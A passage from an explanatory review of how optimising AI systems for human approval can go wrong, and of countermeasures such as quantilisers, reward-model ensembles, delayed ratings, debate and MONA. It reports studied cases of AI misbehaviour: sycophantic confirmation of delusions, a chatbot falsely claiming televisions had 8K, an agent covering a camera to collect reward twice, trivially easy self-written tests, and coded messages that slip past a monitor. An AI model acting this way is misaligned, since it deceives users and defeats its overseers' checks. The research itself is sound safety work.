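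| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain on Arena-style questions did not carry over to general knowledge. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of becoming more capable. But the model may really have improved at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, and the losses on the other test were small. Arena noted that the judge in this experiment was also a language model, so the result does not show how human voters would have responded.

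Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said that all developers may test several versions. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes should correct scores that were high by chance, but not scores that were high because of preferences that voters share.

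### Approval in potentially harmful conversations

The GPT-4o accounts and the leaderboard data don't cover what happened to people after they approved of an answer. The closest large study is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic carried out with outside academics. It looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for such harm.

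The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read them. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The software then grouped similar cases and summarised them for the researchers.

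Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 could severely distort someone's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, the highest rate of any topic, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

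In the worst cases of distorted belief, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". False beliefs most often came from sycophantic agreement and rarely from outright invention. In cases of distorted action, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later wrote that the message "wasn't me". Users had generally asked for these confirmations and messages, and they rarely pushed back.

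The rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. In a check against human labels, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the person's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Small error rates also matter when real cases are rare. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate of severely distorted beliefs.

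To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern was different when the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred. Ratings were well below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but still above average if they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

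Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so these ratings don't show people approving at first and changing their minds later. The low ratings come from different conversations, which the researchers often identified by expressions of regret. People who have just written that they regret following Claude's advice are unlikely to click thumbs-up, so this part of the result is nearly true by definition. The ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Most of these users showed continued belief rather than regret, so they gave no later verdict to correct the first. A predictor fitted to their ratings would learn to predict high ratings for confirming a delusion, and collecting the ratings later might not help.

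The high ratings have other possible explanations. Few users click either button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Differences in topic could also have produced the pattern, for example if people mostly use the buttons to complain about faulty code, but the researchers found similar results within each topic. The ratings cover whole conversations, so a user may have liked the warmth or the clear writing rather than the part the grader marked as harmful. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case their approval would not be a mistake by their own standards.

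The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have received fewer complaints about basic mistakes, which would make potentially harmful conversations a larger share of the rated ones even if they were no more common.

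### Selecting answers with a production-scale predictor

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a predictor would make the problem better or worse. They wrote 3,600 imaginary conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers chose among them using a predictor of about the same size, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was harmful.

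This predictor therefore did not show the preference found in users' ratings, perhaps because its training covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it did not protect users either, since if it had scored these answers lower, it would have picked fewer of them as the number of drafts grew. The test also applied only modest optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5.

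The study's idea of a harmful answer is debatable too. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon is struggling with a report and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat. The other also suggests eating, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The predictor scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. The study counts the first as supporting disempowerment, but many people would still prefer it after eating and thinking it over. In such cases the predictor's scores may be closer to what people would endorse on reflection than the grader's classifications are. The study also found that the grader sometimes classified answers inconsistently for no apparent reason, which could hide a real effect of the predictor.

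### What outsiders can check

Because AI companies hold most of the data on how people use chatbots, outsiders can seldom test findings like these. Anthropic (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each, from April and May 2026. Their contracts allowed them to publish results inconvenient for the company, which could review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves.

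A team at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. This suggests that the passive users in the disempowerment study are not typical. In early results from an Oxford team, which bear more directly on approval, people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. If they use the thumbs buttons the same way, training on those clicks would penalise disagreement, including disagreement that people needed to hear. But users could also be influencing Claude, since friendly users may get warmer replies and people with bad requests may get more refusals.

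None of the three projects, as Anthropic describes them, compares people's approval with how things later turned out for them. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials that come closer. People in these trials used AI systems over a sustained period, and neither trial found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. One of the two is *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The trials suggest that people's willingness to follow advice is a poor guide to whether it helps them, but they did not test whether training on approval was the reason.

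To isolate the effect of maximising approval, a company could train two models that differ only in whether the reward includes users' ratings. It could then assign users to the models at random and ask them some weeks later what they had done with the advice and whether they were still glad of it. Companies such as OpenAI already assign users to models at random when they A/B test a new model, but those tests measure immediate reactions and usage.

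## Tests of countermeasures

Developers can limit the damage from mistaken endorsement by searching less intensively for the highest score, or by improving the judgements that the score predicts. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with simulated judges or on tasks with known answers, where quality is easy to measure.

### Choosing at random from the top outputs

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed replacing the maximiser with a quantiliser (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary outputs, such as the answers a language model already tends to write. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1%, a chatbot could draft 1,000 answers and give one of the ten highest-scoring.

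Sampling only from the top 1% of the ordinary distribution of outputs makes any particular output at most 100 times as likely. Expected harm is therefore at most 100 times its ordinary level, or 1/q times if the sample comes from the top fraction q. This limit holds whether the harm comes from a faulty predictor, a hasty judge or a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

The table applies the idea to the earlier judge who rates one bad answer in a thousand above all the sound ones. As before, the quality of sound answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0, and the bad answer has a quality of −10.

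| How the system chooses | Chance of a bad answer | Average quality | Average quality if the judge made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 35 | 3% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 | 3.2 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| At random from the top 3% | 3% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 100% | −10.0 | 3.4 |

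As the last column shows, if the judge made no mistakes, a quantiliser with q at 1% would give answers about half a standard deviation worse than best-of-1,000. The right q also depends on how common the bad answers are, which the developer usually doesn't know. With q at 0.1%, bad answers fill the whole top group, so the quantiliser always gives one. Best-of-35 does nearly as well here as the best quantiliser, but it gets worse as the number of drafts increases, while a quantiliser with a fixed q does not.

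How much protection the limit gives depends on how safe the ordinary distribution is. If ordinary answers cause serious harm one time in 10,000, a quantiliser with q at 1% could cause it one time in 100. MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the multiplier applies at every step, so a harmful sequence of ten choices could become up to 100^10 times more likely than under the ordinary distribution.

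*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses quantilising agents that sometimes receive false rewards. Suppose that 1,000 situations each have a reported reward of at least 0.8, but 100 of the reports are false and the true reward in those situations is 0. An agent that picks among the 1,000 at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.72. A maximiser picks the situation with the highest reported reward, which may well be one of the 100 with false reports.

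Practical results have been less impressive. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilisers with maximisers and with plain imitation of people on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop and playing video pinball. People performed the tasks to provide examples of ordinary behaviour. Each task had a flawed score, and the maximisers exploited all three. For instance, the robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and the maximiser made it lean forward and fall over.

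The quantilisers beat the maximisers on every task, but clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee and the one where the theory had predicted the best results. Carey points out that the quantilisers learned from a limited sample of human play, whereas the guarantee assumes access to the full distribution. None of the scores came from a judge, so the experiment tests the method but not its use with human endorsement.

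### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual way to restrain RLHF is the KL penalty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label responses, and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against predictors fitted to those labels. 0.2 was the penalty weight needed to stop the gold score from falling late in training, but a penalty that strong also made the final score considerably worse.

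Other experiments point to different settings. Raychev and colleagues got much better stories after weakening their penalty fifty-fold. A developer therefore has to find the right strength by trial, and needs a measure of quality other than the predicted score to recognise it. Early stopping needs such a measure too, since even the provably safe rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a limit on how far score and quality diverge. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail altogether if scores are heavy-tailed.

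In principle, both methods limit harm from the judge's errors as well as the predictor's, because a model that stays close to its starting point rarely gives outputs that were rare at the start. But they do little about common errors, such as the judge's preference for agreement, which can change a model's behaviour while it is still close to its starting point.

### Ensembles of predictors

Coste and colleagues mainly tested ensembles, in which several predictors score each answer. They trained five predictors on the same ratings, but with different random starting values and the data in a different order. They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are cautious, since an answer needs good scores from all five predictors to do well.

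The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 drafts. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single predictor when the ratings were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. The gold score did not decline under either cautious method. It did decline under the plain average when the ratings were noisy, because one predictor's large mistake can still raise the average. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single predictor had needed, and it barely reduced performance.

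Ensembles work when the predictors make different mistakes. If each of five predictors had an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five would overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But predictors that learn from the same ratings also learn the same human errors. If the raters favoured answers promising that an injection would have the patient walking by the weekend, all five predictors would score those answers highly, and taking the lowest score would not help.

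Coste and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this weakness, because they used a gold model as the judge and the errors they added were random. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce exploitation of the predictors' own mistakes but do not eliminate it, because the predictors in an ensemble tend to make similar errors.

### Making best-of-n more cautious

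Several groups have instead changed how best-of-n chooses among its drafts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that ordinary best-of-n can do well with the right number of drafts but gets worse beyond some point. They propose a replacement with a different penalty on drift, based on the chi-squared divergence.

Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability is multiplied by an amount proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and the model never gives answers that score below the threshold. The earlier model gives an ordinary answer scoring 0 in 89.9% of cases, a good answer scoring 1 in 10%, and a corner case scoring 2 in 0.1%. Optimising it under a KL penalty raises the good answer's share to at most about 63%, and at that setting the corner case's share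 is 19%. With a suitable chi-squared penalty, the model gives the good answer 98% of the time and the corner case 2%. No answer becomes more than 20 times as likely as before, which is the same limit that a quantiliser with q at 5% would impose.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method's guarantee does not weaken as drafts are added, and that no method given only the predictor's average error can have a much better one. The gains in their tests, which used questions with known answers, were smaller than the theory might suggest. They compared the cautious method with best-of-n on three sets of questions with four predictors, using the language model Phi-3-Mini. The cautious method had the higher average accuracy in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error overlapped in all but one. The exception was school mathematics with the weakest predictor, where best-of-8,192 did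 5.6% worse than using no selection and the cautious method did 0.9% better. They picked the best penalty strength for each comparison but kept best-of-n at 8,192 drafts, which favours their method.

Another option is to keep best-of-n and find the right number of drafts. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, average quality has at most one turning point as the number of drafts grows. Suppose an answer's quality equals its rank by predicted score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that answers in the top 5% are worthless. Average quality is 0.45 with one draft, peaks at 0.62 with four and falls to 0.07 with fifty. Because there is only one peak, their algorithm, HedgeTune, can find it with a simple numerical search, using a sample of answers with both predicted and true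 scores.

HedgeTune can also tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks a draft at random but favours high scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the predictor misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more drafts, tuned soft selection had an average true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also tried predictors trained on a gold model's verdicts. Tuning recovered the peak quality in cases where quality rose and then fell. If a predictor was always misleading, the best setting was to ignore its scores.

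HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger language model or a more expensive predictor, but any errors in those scores would then affect the tuning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a small model learned to fool a much larger judge, calibrating against that judge would have led to more optimisation. Careful human judgements would be a safer source and might be affordable, since tuning one number takes far fewer ratings than training a predictor. However, neither Huang's group nor Khalaf's tested its method with people.

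Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that are unusual for the predictor. They train a small network to reproduce the predictor's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose from 512 drafts. They trained the small network only on GSM8K-type questions.

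| Questions | Predicted score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets, even on kinds of question that the network had not seen. But on the two harder sets, choosing the most typical draft and ignoring the predicted score worked best. The predictor must have made the choices worse there, so the size of the improvement partly reflects how poor the predictor was. A penalty for unusual answers also does nothing about errors that people make in judging ordinary ones. For example, flattery is common, so a flattering answer would not look unusual.

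Results from robotics suggest that none of these adjustments works everywhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that chose among up to 75 possible movements at a time. A separate simulation scored the movements for progress and safety, and the researchers deliberately introduced errors into it. Over 60 tasks, the share completed safely rose from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0% with 75 options, compared with 49.8% when the scoring was accurate. More search helped on average, but it sharply reduced safe completions in some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, they fell from 50% with five options to 10% with 75, although each of those figures comes from only ten attempts.

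Khattar and colleagues also tested a filter that rejected every movement the scoring simulation predicted to be unsafe. In one set of decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter rose from 95 with five options to 161 with 75 options. The larger search was finding more movements that the simulation wrongly predicted to be safe, and a filter that relies on those predictions cannot remove them.

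Soft selection raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another, but barely helped with the third. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Adjusting the relative weight of progress and safety greatly improved results on one group of tasks but worsened them overall for one type of error.

### Ratings given after the outcome

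All the methods so far accept the ratings as they are. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to improve them by collecting them only after raters have seen how the advice turned out. When people rate advice straight after reading it, they have to guess the outcome, and the advice itself influences their guess, so a system can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. The delay is meant to close this gap between quick and considered judgement.

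Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. A language model predicts what the user would do and what would follow, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the advice. This model does not see the advice, so persuasive wording cannot make its prediction more favourable.

They tested the idea on chatbots that advised customers about products, restaurants or courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. If the product had the feature, the purchase scored up to 1, with cheaper products scoring higher. Buying nothing scored 0. A larger language model played both customer and rater.

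When ratings were immediate, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When ratings were given after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and value rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K. Chatbots trained on these later ratings also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although they had trained only on shopping.

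Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, and report that participants made better choices with the chatbot trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it. This is stronger evidence than most countermeasures have. But the training data came from simulated raters, so the study did not test whether people give better ratings when they see simulated outcomes.

The method depends on the simulation being right about what matters. A chatbot can't use persuasion to improve the simulator's forecast, but it can learn to recommend options whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. The shopping task left little room for this, because a product either had the feature or did not. A simulator based only on the published trials would predict that the woman with the painful knee would do well after the injection, and would miss any damage that appeared ten years later. Later ratings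 also help only if the outcome reveals the mistake. In Anthropic's study of Claude, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations above average.

### Critique and debate

Another way to improve a quick judgement is to help the judge, as Christiano proposed for his overseer. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to point out errors in computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to those written by human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than paid reviewers, but it sometimes reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

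*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) also tested debate with human judges, who answered questions about stories they could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story argued for different answers, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. More skilful advisers seemed to make debates more accurate and single-adviser sessions less accurate, which is encouraging given concerns about increasingly persuasive AI.

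Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Using best-of-n to select more persuasive arguments also made judges more accurate, so selecting for persuasion doesn't always work against the truth. The evaluators studied by Wen and colleagues, who heard from only one side, became less accurate.

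The design of these debates favoured the truth because the answer was in the story and judges could rely on verified quotations from it. A debater defending the knee injection, by contrast, could quote a real trial that was too short to reveal the damage, and the opponent might have nothing to quote in reply. Debate and critique bring a judge closer to considered endorsement, but they can't supply knowledge that neither adviser has. These tests measured how accurately people judge with help, but none involved training a chatbot on assisted judgements to see whether it would learn to exploit the remaining errors.

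### Rewarding steps by forecast

A system that acts over many steps can influence how people later judge its work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive to do so. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

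reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast

Under MONA, the overseer forecasts the benefit of a step without seeing what it leads to, an approach that resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent. In one test environment, a simulated agent earns a reward when a camera sees it deliver a block. With ordinary training, the agent learned to cover the camera first and then collect the reward twice. Under MONA, covering the camera earns no immediate reward, and no sensible overseer would forecast any benefit from it, so training does not encourage it even if the overseer does not understand or notice the trick.

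In the other two environments, the agents were language models. In one, the agent wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass, so it scored well on its own tests and badly on a better set that the researchers had kept hidden. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but much better on the hidden ones. This comparison used ten training runs for each method. In the other environment, an agent reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked that it did not mention the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to pass that information on in coded form, and MONA prevented this.

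An agent trained with MONA will not learn even a highly effective strategy if the overseer cannot foresee why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems that people can't supervise well, but they do not recommend training present systems with MONA because they consider the current risks too limited to justify the loss. They also found that the agents could go back to exploiting the reward over several steps if the overseer's approval depended on actual results. This finding weakens the case for collecting ratings after the outcome is known. Seeing the outcome spares the judge from guessing, but an agent that can affect what the judge sees then has a reason to make the outcome look good. Simulated outcomes avoid some of this danger, because the agent doesn't control them.

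All three environments were simulations in which the researchers could measure the true result, so the tests don't show how well human overseers would forecast results. MONA also doesn't address single actions that people overrate. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering reply gets its high rating in one step.
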